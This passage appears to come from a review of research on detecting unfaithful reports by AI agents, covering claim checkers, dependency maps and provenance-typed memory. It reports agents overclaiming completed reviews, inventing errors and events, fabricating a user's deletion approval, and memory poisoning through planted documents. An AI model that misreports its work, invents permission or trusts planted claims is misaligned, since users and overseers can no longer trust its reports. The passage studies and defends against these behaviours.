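The main tau2-bench classifier takes only the closing message as input, so it can't check whether the record supports it. It gives two identical messages the same score even if one customer received a refund and the other didn't. The classifier has learned which wording tends to go with failure.

That wording goes beyond a few stock phrases. When Advani removed the 30 most informative words and phrases, the AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939, and a classifier trained on everything except the closing message still reached 0.924. But in these tests the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could do well by learning which tasks agents usually fail. The AUROC fell to 0.70 or below when a classifier was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind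 from the new domain raised the best classifier's AUROC to 0.83.

A small experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o turned 50 honest failures into false successes by rewriting their closing messages to confidently claim success. The classifier rated only 10 of them as more likely than not to be false successes. The classifier can still help choose which conversations a person should read first, but half of its flags were wrong at the 10% setting.

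### Checking each claim against the records

A language model can do much better when it checks individual claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker, built on GPT-6 Astra, for the reports that coding agents write after a job. The model picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each one with the session records and gives its evidence. On 2,356 human-labelled claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

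The same model did worse when the researchers gave it the same records and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims, and 79% of its flags were correct. Detailed instructions seem to help, though the two procedures differed in several ways. The contrast with the tau2-bench judges is harder to interpret because those judges were older models and had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share some of the checker's errors.

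Some of the remaining disagreements were about what counts as support. In one session, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The records showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The checker flagged the claim, but the human annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file.

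### What do coding agents get wrong?

The reports came from real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public software projects. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't establish. The checker's published scores imply that about one in five of the 2,356 individual claims was unfaithful.

Few of the errors seem to involve wholly invented work. Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated what its work achieved in 69% of them, and had misreported whether or when it took an action, or what the action changed, in only 4%. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." Another ran a code-checking tool, filtered the output down to the number of files checked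 (236) and fixes applied (none), then announced "All clean." The check had run, but the filter would have removed any errors it found. Because the collection depends on users noticing a problem, it probably under-represents claims that are hard to check.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a narrower claim, that an agent had reviewed every file it was asked to. They gave twelve recent models five tasks, such as a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs, in 1,140 total runs. A program counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. An LLM judge then compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of files it had and hadn't opened.

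The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. They explicitly claimed a full review in 53% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Only runs in the first group contained an explicit false claim, so the closest figure to a rate of unsupported assertions is that group's share of all runs, which is 36%.

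Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. In another experiment with Claude and GPT models, telling an agent to delegate work to other agents made complete reviews more common, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

The tasks were feasible, and the prompts didn't encourage agents to cut corners. But the researchers chose large collections of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and agents probably make fewer false claims on short tasks.

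A developer's own figures can be far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports how often automated classifiers flagged training runs for a final report that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training environments, they flagged 0.18% of runs for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

The 0.18% and 36% figures could both be right. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases and applied it to many kinds of training tasks, including ones the model completed. Smaller overstatements, such as claiming a full review after skipping one file in fifty, might not count as clear-cut. The classifier's figure is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter false reports, and even the comparison covers only behaviour in training.

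### Invented results, errors and permissions

Some agents report events that never happened. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases by freezing a run just before a critical step and asking the model for its next action. In one case, an agent has to send new passwords to several colleagues. It tries to switch from its chat with Mike to one with Mark, but the screen still shows Mike's chat. The agent acts as though the switch had worked and sends Mark's information to Mike. In another case, a colleague asks the agent a question that its instructions don't cover, and it answers "1-2 weeks", though nothing in its context supports that estimate.

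The agent may also be unable to see whether its action worked. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which had its own email account, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher approved a drastic alternative, Ash wiped its local email setup and said that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash later described the incident in a public post, and another agent listed Ash as having "accessed and deleted confidential information", repeating part of the false report. The study collected cases like this one and doesn't estimate how often they occur.

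*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes agents that invent technical faults. In a trial of a banking agent based on GPT-4o, a user threatened that the connection would "die" unless the agent handed over some information. The agent answered three times with what looked like a Python error message, then went back to normal when the user offered a one-time password. According to the researchers, no such errors had occurred. Invented errors are easy to detect if the program keeps its own error log, because a real error would appear there as well as in the chat.

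The researchers then tried to reproduce the behaviour by giving GPT-4o conflicting instructions. The agent had to help customers with a request that its rules blocked, and the researchers removed its options for replying honestly one by one. For example, they deleted the data it might have revealed and told it to stay in character. In one conversation, the agent blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records and a "billing module", though its instructions mentioned only a loading screen. It invented such details in 6 of 8 long sessions, in between 1 and 30 of the 60 turns. It invented none in 360 turns under the milder settings, where it could still reply honestly.

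Rodríguez and colleagues call the invented faults spontaneous, but their instructions accumulated from one setting to the next. By the time the faults appeared, the instructions allowed plausible explanations and included hints towards this kind of excuse. The experiment tested only GPT-4o, an older model. It shows that the model would invent faults when it had almost no honest reply left, but not how often ordinary business rules create that situation.

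Agents can also invent permissions. Anthropic found that when Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, it made up a quotation from the user. This was one of several kinds of rule-bending that together appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Searching the user's messages for the quotation would have revealed the fabrication, but checking only that the approval field was filled in would not have.

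### Why do agents claim success?

The record can show that a report is false without showing why the agent made it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that move around and handle objects, and found false reports of success even when the agent had made no progress. The agent may have misjudged the situation, or it may end runs by reporting success by default. Both explanations would produce the same outward behavior, but the model's activations might help to distinguish them.

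Training may also fail to discourage false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) compares two training runs in which an agent had to deliver some audio clips and report on the delivery accurately. Both agents tried to deliver the clips before they had permission, and the tool rejected the attempts. One agent apologised and acknowledged the failure, while the other said it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the delivery, and both received full reward because the scoring program checked only the final state. To reward the truthful report over the false one, the program would also have had to compare each agent's message with the rejected tool call.

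## How does a checker follow support when a fact is withdrawn?

A fact in the record no longer supports a statement once someone has corrected it, but the old version usually stays in the context beside the correction. Suppose a shop's agent learns that a courier will collect a camera on Monday, works out that it will arrive on Wednesday, and tells the customer. The courier then cancels the collection. If the agent repeats "it arrives on Wednesday", a checker that searches the context will find the earlier statement and the collection date it was based on. A search for conflicting statements may miss the cancellation, because it doesn't mention Wednesday.

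To tell which claims are still supported after a fact is withdrawn, a checker has to know which claims depend on which others. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that tracks these dependencies during a conversation. A language model, called the interpreter, reads each utterance and turns it into updates. An ordinary program applies the updates and can then test a new statement without calling a model.

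### The dependency map

He and colleagues call the stored structure a dependency map. Each claim gets its own entry, so two people who say the same thing create two entries. An entry lists the other entries it directly rests on and has one of four standing labels:

- "active" means that the claim is in good standing;
- "weakened" means that someone has given evidence against it;
- "abandoned" means that someone has retracted or flatly contradicted it;
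- "resolved" means that the group, or someone with the authority to decide, has accepted it.

The map also records who is committed to each claim, which claims count against others, and how plausible the participants find different situations, but the support check uses only the lists and labels.

The interpreter assigns one or more of eight operations to each utterance.

| Operation | Example | Effect on the map |
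|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The courier collects on Monday." | Adds an active entry that rests on nothing else |
| Hypothesise | "Then it should arrive on Wednesday." | Adds an active entry linked to what it rests on |
| Support | "The courier also guarantees Wednesday." | Adds the new evidence to an existing entry's list |
| Undermine | "Their vans were late all last week." | Changes an active entry to weakened |
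| Revise | "They aren't collecting on Monday after all." | Changes an entry to abandoned |
| Expand awareness | "There's a pickup point near her house." | Adds a possibility nobody had considered |
| Resolve | "Agreed, we'll use the courier." | Changes an entry to resolved |
| Question | "When does she get home?" | Adds an open question |

Formally, a hypothesis must explain something surprising, but in one test He and colleagues also enter ordinary chains of reasoning as hypotheses.

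In a dialogue written to show how the labels are used, three engineers are investigating failed logins and payments, and one suggests that a faulty data store is causing the login failures. Another notices that the error messages refer to expired login tokens, and a faulty data store would not produce those messages. The suggestion's label changes to "weakened". Two turns later she rules the suggestion out, and the label changes to "abandoned". The entry stays in the map with the evidence against it, so anyone can later look up why the group dropped the idea.

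No operation restores a weakened or abandoned entry. If the objection was a mistake, someone has to state the claim again as a new entry. Conclusions linked to the old entry will keep failing the check until someone restates them too.

### The support check

Let S be the set of entries labelled active or resolved, and let Dep(a) be the entries that entry a directly rests on. To check a statement, the program starts from its entry, follows every link, then follows the links of the entries it reaches, and so on. Write Dep\*(a) for everything it reaches, including a itself. The statement is grounded if

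Dep\*(a) ⊆ S,

which means that the claim and everything it rests on, directly or indirectly, still stand. A statement with no matching entry is ungrounded.

The program can also work in the other direction. Given a withdrawn entry b, it finds the conclusions that rested on it:

- X₀ = {a : b ∈ Dep(a)}
- Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∪ {a : Dep(a) ∩ Xₖ ≠ ∅}

X₀ contains the entries that rest directly on b. Each round adds the entries that rest on something already found, and the process stops when a round adds nothing. The result is the affected set, Affected\*(b).

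Here is the courier case with six claims, all labelled active.

| Entry | Claim | Rests directly on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The courier collects on Monday | nothing |
| B | Delivery takes two days | nothing |
| C | The customer is at home on Wednesday | nothing |
| D | The camera arrives on Wednesday | A, B |
| E | The customer can sign for it herself | C, D |
| F | The parcel needs two days' insurance | B |

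The courier cancels the Monday collection, so A becomes abandoned. Only D rests directly on A, which gives X₀ = {D}. E rests on D, so X₁ = {D, E}. Nothing rests on E, so the process stops with {D, E} as the affected set. B, C and F are unaffected.

Revising A changes only A's label. D and E are still labelled active, so a checker that looked only at labels would let the agent say "you can sign for it yourself". Tracing support back from E leads to A, which is no longer active, so the statement is ungrounded. Tracing back from F leads only to B, so that check succeeds.

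### Claims with more than one source of support

A conclusion can still be supported after one of its reasons is withdrawn. Suppose the courier also guarantees delivery on Wednesday, and the agent adds this guarantee, G, to D's list of support, making it {A, B, G}. If the courier then cancels the Monday collection but keeps the guarantee, D still has a good basis, but the check rejects it because A has been withdrawn. The check also rejects D if the courier withdraws only the guarantee, even though D passed on A and B alone before the guarantee was added. Under this rule, extra evidence makes a claim easier to reject, because withdrawing any one item is enough.

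One of the older systems that inspired this work, described in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978), let a belief have several justifications, each with its own list of conditions. It kept the belief if at least one justification was valid. D would then have the justifications {A, B} and {G}, and the system would keep D if only one of them failed. The map of He and colleagues can represent this with two separate entries for the same claim, but the verdict then depends on which entry the checker matches to the statement.

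Language models make a similar mistake without a dependency map. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten models a simple rule: choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In some cases candidate B had both priority and the highest score, so B was still the right choice after the user withdrew the priority. The models had all answered correctly at first, but after the withdrawal they chose B only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal should have changed the answer, they were right 93.1% of the time. Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. A check would also flag B if its dependency map linked the choice of B only to B's priority.

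A flag is therefore best treated as a reason to recheck the claim. He and colleagues send ungrounded statements for another attempt, retraction or human review. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) adds a step in which a model considers the case without the premise, then judges whether the dependent claim fails, holds on independent support or remains undetermined. This step would keep D, provided the model judges the remaining evidence correctly.

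The check can also be too lenient. An active entry that cites no other entries passes automatically. If the camera seller's agent guesses "You can pay 900" and the interpreter records this as an observation, the agent can repeat the guess and pass every time. Two active claims that cite only each other also pass, because the program visits each entry once and finds both active. Doyle's system, by contrast, required a non-circular chain back to basic premises. Being grounded is therefore weaker than being supported, because a claim counts as grounded when everything in its recorded basis is still active, even if that basis was poor from the start.

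### What do the proofs cover?

He and colleagues prove three main results about the map. Updates keep entries in good standing free of recorded attacks. The affected set contains exactly the entries with a chain of recorded links to the withdrawn one, so removing them leaves every other entry in place. Both queries take time proportional to the number of entries plus the number of links.

These results cover only what the map records, so two standing claims can still contradict each other if the interpreter never recorded the conflict. The affected set is also exact only with respect to recorded links. It includes conclusions like D that have other support, and misses conclusions whose links the interpreter left out.

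The guarantees are useful only if the interpreter reads each utterance correctly, which is hardest when a correction is implicit. By default, if someone says "collection is on Tuesday" without mentioning the earlier date, the interpreter adds a new observation and keeps the old one. *TRACE* (2026), a system for managing shared memory, uses one model step to propose implicit conflicts and another to verify them. These steps must distinguish a change of destination, which can invalidate a travel recommendation, from a conversation about trains, which doesn't invalidate an itinerary. According to the paper, they may still miss some conflicts.

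Another assumption is that someone has correctly matched the statement to an entry before the walk begins. When an agent says "you'll have it midweek", the checker has to decide whether that refers to entry D. If it picks F, the walk will succeed for the wrong claim. He and colleagues also assume that an attacker may influence the statement but can't alter the conversation record or the map.

A retraction query took less than half a microsecond on artificial maps of up to 2,000 turns, but that time doesn't include building the map. Building a map from a stream of facts only 6,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process) took the interpreter about 97,000 tokens. The researchers estimate that after about 16 questions, this approach uses fewer tokens in total than giving a model the full stream each time.

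### Do models answer better with the map?

He and colleagues tested the map mainly by using it to choose what a model reads before answering a question. They compared giving a model the whole conversation, statements found by a standard search, or material from the map. In some runs, the program learned which facts had changed from the benchmark's structured data. In others, GPT-4o worked this out from the raw text.

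ReviseQA, by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, tests whether models revise their conclusions when someone adds or retracts information. A study by He and colleagues used 930 ReviseQA scenarios, with seven edits each, and a set of questions from MemoryAgentBench, which *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced. The MemoryAgentBench set presents up to 18,332 numbered facts, 35–40% of which are replaced by later ones, and asks for current values. Some questions need one fact, and others a chain.

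The table shows the results with structured updates. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the second is for GPT-4o.

| Share correct | Full conversation | Search | Map, structured updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits both right | 13% / 48% | 36% / 51% | 54% / 63% |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits right | 1% / 16% | 15% / 24% | 20% / 35% |
| MemoryAgentBench, one fact | 38% / 40% | 46% / 95% | 98% / 98% |
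| MemoryAgentBench, chain of facts | 6% / 6% | 4% / 13% | 64% / 74% |

GPT-4o's full-conversation figures for MemoryAgentBench cover only the shortest of the four streams. On ReviseQA, GPT-4o got all seven edits right in only about a third of scenarios even when it was given the current premises, so tracking support doesn't help if the model then reasons badly from the premises that remain.

Most of the gain on chained questions came from following links between facts that mention the same person, place or thing. These links help the model find relevant facts, but they don't show which facts support a conclusion. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on these questions was 6.5% with ordinary search, 22.8% when the search was limited to currently accepted facts, and 71.5% with the full method, which also follows the links. On single-fact questions, removing replaced facts accounted for the whole gain,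 from 70.8% to 98.0%.

The benchmark has a flaw that also affects the chained questions. For 61 of the 400, the only chain the researchers found to the expected answer uses a replaced fact. A system that tracks every correction will probably get these questions wrong.

Results changed little when GPT-4o built the map from raw text. On ReviseQA, accuracy after two edits and after all seven stayed within about 2.3 percentage points of the structured runs for all five answering models. On the two shorter MemoryAgentBench streams, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points for the three models tested. GPT-4o recorded a removal at 4,355 of the 4,361 ReviseQA steps that withdrew a premise of the conclusion. However, changes are explicit in these benchmarks and often aren't in ordinary conversation.

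BEAM, introduced in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), is closer to ordinary conversation. It tests different memory abilities with questions at the end of long conversations. He et al. used 20 conversations and 400 questions, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. BEAM has no structured updates, so every run with the map relied on the interpreter.

On questions where someone had later revised part of the evidence, the map averaged 0.249 and search averaged 0.202. On questions where none of the evidence had been revised, the map averaged 0.347 and search averaged 0.353. We would expect this pattern if tracking corrections helps, but the gain was small and statistically significant for only three of the five models. The grouping of questions also relied on the map, so the interpreter's mistakes could have put some questions in the wrong group.

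### How accurate is the interpreter?

He and colleagues tested the interpreter separately on two dialogues they had written, the 13-turn debugging session and a 19-turn meeting about software design. They report the share of utterances for which it produced exactly the right set of operations, and F1, a score out of 1 that falls when the interpreter misses operations or adds wrong ones.

In the debugging session, Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 0.91 and assigned exactly the right operations to 63% of utterances when its prompt included definitions of the operations and the current state of the map. GPT-4o, the interpreter in the benchmark runs, had an F1 of 0.81 and got 52% of utterances exactly right. When the prompt gave only the name and a short explanation of each operation, Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell to 0.66 and 11%.

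Performance was worse at the four turns where a claim's standing or the group's awareness changed. Even with the fuller prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled these turns exactly right 30% of the time and GPT-4o 50%. These turns matter most to a checker because a missed revision leaves a false premise in place. The test covers only a few turns and older models, and newer models may well do better. But exact matches on operations don't show whether the interpreter linked each claim to the right premises, which the walk depends on.

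A test by He and colleagues used 64 cases from investigation files that already state which steps depend on which, and asked which steps would lose support if one were withdrawn. The affected-set query was right in all 64 cases, while a query that looked only one link away was right in 13. This confirms that the program follows indirect links correctly, but it doesn't test the interpreter, which had no part in finding the links. GPT-4o was also right in all 64 cases when it saw only the relevant chain, and in 61 when it saw all the case's linked steps, so the program's main advantages here were cost and consistency.

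### How often would it catch an unsupported statement?

The benchmark runs give only indirect evidence about the grounding check. They measure whether a model answers correctly after reading facts chosen with the map, but a model can ignore accurate facts or reach the right answer from an outdated map. They don't count how often the check accepts an ungrounded statement or rejects a grounded one.

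Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, show that the accuracy of a memory system's labels can be only weakly connected to the accuracy of its answers. Their system uses links supplied by the benchmark to mark records that depend on an outdated fact. When they switched off this marking, the labels for dependent records became much less accurate, but wrong answers rose only from 3 to 11 out of 300, which was not a statistically significant difference.

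*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring detection. It tested agents that stored verification results and published items, such as software packages, that had passed. A package might pass because a component passed, and the component because its signing key was valid. If someone revoked the key, the notice named only the key. Agents whose memory held separate facts still published 62% of the items that had failed because of a problem further up the chain.

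The Tether system stores the exact component versions each result depends on. If any of them fails, however far up the chain, Tether marks the result as unsettled and leaves the agent to check it again. With Tether, agents published 0.3% of these failing items and made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Tether withdrew 6,803 of the 6,838 stored passes that an upstream failure had made invalid. It also withdrew 9.6% of the passes that still held, because it treats any newer version of a component as a reason to check again.

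In those tests, users stated the dependencies in the same session as the verification. When users stated them in an earlier session, Tether recorded 84% of the links and agents published 9.4% of the failing items. When users stated them in a later session, Tether recorded 66% and agents published 22.1%. Missing links explain nearly all the cases where agents published failing items. Across all three timings, agents published 1 of the 370 failing items whose chain was complete and 40 of the 81 whose chain had a gap.

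When links were incomplete, a cruder method was safer than Tether. It treated every stored pass as unsettled after any failure, and agents published none of the 451 failing items, though they made about 40% more checks than with Tether. A checker of statements could similarly flag every conclusion drawn before a correction. This would raise many false alarms, including one for the parcel insurance in the courier example, but it would not depend on the right links having been recorded.

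## What may an agent with long-term memory say about its past?

Suppose an agent reads a document in which someone has planted a claim that the agent's user wants her data made public. A background process later condenses the session into a user profile and writes "prefers public sharing". Weeks later, the agent retrieves this line and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." She never did, but a checker that searches the agent's memory will find the preference and pass the statement. He and Yu use this case to argue that storing a claim makes it available to the agent but doesn't make it any better supported.

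### How memories lose their origins

The same thing can happen without an attacker. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches. The user moves on without answering. When the next pitch arrives, the assistant should ask before declining it, but its memory may list the offer as the user's instruction. The researchers tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with two models each. Depending on the agent and model, 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals that stayed in memory were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user.

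Memory systems can also attribute a preference to the wrong person. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote posts promoting an attacker's tool for a platform where agents share experiences. Each post quoted a chat in which the publisher's own user preferred that tool. The chat called this person only "user", and the agents that read it tended to store the preference as their own user's. On average across five memory systems and six models, the agents then chose the tool about 92% of the time. A tag recording only the text's source would not have revealed the mistake, because each post correctly named its publisher.

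Even an accurate memory can lose its caveats. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave language models notes containing claims that an action was authorised, each marked "unverified". The models rewrote the notes as summaries for another agent or as compressed memory entries. Two stronger models judged whether a reader could still tell that nobody had verified the claim. The summaries left this out entirely in 10–13% of 60 cases, a range that reflects disagreements between the judges. The memory entries left it out in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model. One output read, "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization."

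| Model | Status lost in summaries | Status lost in memory entries (50 per model) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 12 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 12 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5–7 of 12 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 of 12 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 12 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | not tested | 44% |

Hu's breakdown shows that the smallest model caused nearly all the losses in summaries. Each of the four models that both summarized and compressed lost the status more often when compressing. All six models are small and date from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

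Newer models still change how certain a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and used an LLM judge to compare the certainty of each version. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 17% of the sentences and GPT-5.4 raised 16%. Repeated paraphrasing can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which matters for memory systems that keep summarising their own summaries. With scientific sentences, instructions to preserve meaning and certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases only from 51% to 40%. These judgments are somewhat subjective, and human annotators agreed only weakly with one another.

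### Typed provenance

If models can't reliably keep a caveat when they rewrite a memory, the program can store the caveat in a separate field that they don't rewrite. In He and Yu's design, every stored item has a role, such as "report" or "hypothesis", and links to the items it came from. Each item also has a validity period and a list of the people, purposes and tasks for which the agent may use it. Permission granted for 2024 therefore doesn't support "I have your permission" in 2026, and consent to tell one colleague doesn't extend to another.

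There are nine roles in three groups:

- Grounded items are observed events and attributed reports, which record that a particular person said something.
- Derived items are deterministic calculations, interpretations of memories, and recorded beliefs.
- Unverified items are the model's own prior knowledge, unverified retrieved text, probabilistic interpretations and hypotheses.

If a rule allows an item to be given a new role, the program creates a new item linked to the old one, which keeps its original role. A message that the program has authenticated as the user's can become an attributed report. A report can become an interpretation that keeps the attribution, and an interpretation can become a recorded belief if someone authorized to endorse it does so. Something the model produced only from its training can become a labelled hypothesis. But nothing that depends on an unverified item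 can become an observed event or an attributed report.

This last rule blocks the route that the planted preference took, because the document is unverified retrieved text and no summary of it can become a report of what the user said. However, the fixed ban covers only the two grounded roles. The operator's policy determines what else may enter memory as an interpretation or belief and what may count as support, so a careless policy could still let the planted preference through.

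*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* proposes a similar classification for tools. A database query observes the world, and a sorting function computes something from observations, so the agent may treat both results as observations. A tool that prompts another language model for a judgment only generates text, so the agent should not treat its output as an observation. The paper reports no experiments. A second model can still be useful as a checker, because it can find support already in the record, even though its agreement adds no new support.

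### When do two records count as separate evidence?

Some policies require two independent sources before an agent may state something. He and Yu trace each record back to its roots, which are the original items from which it derives. Let R(u) be the set of roots of record u that the policy recognises as sources. Records u and v are independent only if

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

Suppose an agent reads on a web page, w, that its user has moved to Leeds, and the page counts as a source under the policy. The agent summarises the page on Monday and again on Tuesday, then summarises Tuesday's summary on Wednesday. Its memory now contains three differently worded records of the move. All three have R = {w}, so every pair overlaps and the records count as one source.

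If the user then sends an authenticated message, m, saying that she has moved, the agent has two sources, because {w} ∩ {m} = ∅. A fourth summary written from both the page and the message has the roots {w, m}, which overlap with both {w} and {m}, so it adds no further source.

Root sets must also be non-empty. An empty set overlaps with nothing, so without this condition a claim with no recognised source would count as independent of everything.

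*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that the two-source rule in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications. Language models don't reliably count evidence this way. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on 13 models in which repetition could reverse a preference for the more credible source, and other work in which documents paraphrasing one argument outweighed distinct support. Yet copies seem to add little useful information. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that giving models extra copies or paraphrases of a document mostly didn't change the correctness of their answers.

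The independence rule can use only the origins that the system has recorded. If two news sites copy the same press release and nobody records this, their articles appear to have different origins and pass as independent. The rule can also be too strict. Two people who each saw a meeting might both check its date in a shared calendar before writing their reports. If the system records the calendar as a source for both reports, the reports fail the test even though each person saw the meeting.

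### Statuses and flags

To check a claim about the past, the program gives the underlying question exactly one of three statuses, plus any flags that apply.

| Label | When it applies | What the agent may say |
|---|---|---|
| Status: Supported | Stored items satisfy the policy | The claim, with its source |
| Status: Unknown | No item that the recipient may see gives adequate support | That it has no recorded evidence, but not that the claim is false |
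| Status: Unavailable | A necessary item has been erased, sealed or lost | That the record is unavailable, if the policy permits |
| Flag: Conflicted | Current items disagree | That they disagree, or nothing |
| Flag: Withheld | Relevant items exist, but the recipient may not see them | A neutral reply that confirms nothing |
| Flag: Stale | Relevant items exist, but they are not valid at the time in question | The claim with its date, or nothing |

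An expired permission is Unknown and Stale. If memory contains two current home addresses, each with enough support to pass on its own, the result is Supported and Conflicted. The agent may then report the disagreement, but it may not state either address as fact.

There is no status for a claim that the evidence refutes. If the user has corrected her preferred language from French to German, the question "Which language does she prefer?" is Supported, with German as the answer. A draft containing "French" as the answer fails because it doesn't match that answer.

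### Why "I may not tell you" can disclose something

Suppose a colleague asks an agent about a user's medical diagnosis. If the agent says "I may not tell you" when it has a record and "I have no record" when it doesn't, the refusal reveals that a record exists. The colleague learns this protected fact without seeing any of the record's text. This happens whenever the two cases always produce distinguishable replies and the questioner knows the rules, as He and Yu show.

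The proposed solution is for the agent to give the same neutral reply whenever the policy requires the record's existence to stay secret. The component that writes the reply receives the same input whether the result is Withheld, Unavailable or Unknown, so the reply can't reveal which it was.

If the agent replies "I have no record of that" when a record exists, it protects a secret by making a false, unsupported assertion. "I can't confirm anything about that" works in all three cases. The drawback is that people will get this vague answer even when the agent has nothing to hide.

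### The release gate

Labels in memory don't stop a model from inventing a past event while it writes. He and Yu therefore place a gate between the model's draft and the recipient. It works as follows:

1. The gate extracts every claim about the agent, its user or their named relationships.
2. It looks up the status and flags for each claim.
3. It releases a claim only if the claim matches a supported item exactly, includes any required qualification and is something the recipient may hear.
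4. It checks whether the memory has changed since the model received its context. If so, it repeats the check against the new memory or, where the policy allows, adds a phrase such as "as of our last session".
5. If any claim fails, it blocks the draft. The model may revise it, but the new version starts again at step 1.

In the opening case, the gate would extract the claim that the user asked for public sharing. If the policy doesn't count the planted document as support, the claim's status would be Unknown, so the gate would block the sentence. The agent could instead say that it has no record of such a request. The design also rechecks claims when someone withdraws a source, and keeps a claim if another complete basis for it remains.

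### What the test covered

He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19, releasing the statement without qualification would have been unsafe. These included a simulated event presented as a real observation, an expired permission, and a chain of summaries leading back to one source. The other five were controls, in which the statement had proper support.

| Release rule | Unsafe statements released unqualified | Supported controls kept |
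|---|---|---|
| Treats stored text and the model's own knowledge as fact | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Checks source tags | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Typed roles and release gate | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The gate blocked 17 of the 19 unsafe statements. In the other two cases, the stored records conflicted, and the gate released a qualified reply about their status.

The test involved no language model. He and Yu supplied structured claims with their roots listed, so the program didn't have to extract claims from text or trace records back to their origins. They also wrote both the rules and the expected answers. The result confirms that the program follows those rules in these cases, much as a software test would, and He and Yu describe it similarly. It gives no estimate of how often the gate would fail in a working agent. The contrast with 19 and 18 is also not very informative, because the first comparison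 rule releases everything and the second checks only tags.

He and Yu also prove that every governed claim the gate releases satisfies its rules. The proof assumes that the program extracts all such claims correctly, that its individual checks work, and that no message bypasses the gate. Correct extraction is a demanding assumption, because the results in QUACK depended heavily on the extractor. He and Yu warn about presuppositions, as when an agent writes "Since you asked me to share it, I've posted the file" to a user who never asked.

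### Similar designs with real models

Chen and colleagues tested a related design on running agents. Their Grounding Layer keeps a ledger that records each proposal, who made it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The layer checks this ledger before the agent takes a consequential action, and can consult the original conversation for anything missing from the ledger.

The main score is the share of matched pairs in which the agent acts on an accepted proposal and asks before acting on an ignored one. An agent that always acts or always asks therefore scores zero. With the LangMem memory system, the layer raised the score from 17% to 36% for a DeepSeek model and from 21% to 51% for a Qwen model. Unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% for the DeepSeek model and from 44% to 8% for the Qwen model.

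Even with the full conversation, the two models scored only 6% and 13% without the layer; adding it raised these scores to 56% and 49%. It is less clear how much the ledger contributes beyond the checks. With another memory system, the researchers compared the layer with a version that applied the same rules and could read the original conversation but kept no ledger. The ledger helped the DeepSeek model, but the difference for Qwen was not statistically significant. All these results concern actions, and an agent that asks before acting might still misdescribe what the user had agreed to.

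*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests typed memory on question answering. Its system, MemIR, separates word-for-word passages, search cues and claims. Only claims count as facts, and each claim must link to at least one passage. If the retrieved facts don't answer the question, the model should say the evidence is insufficient.

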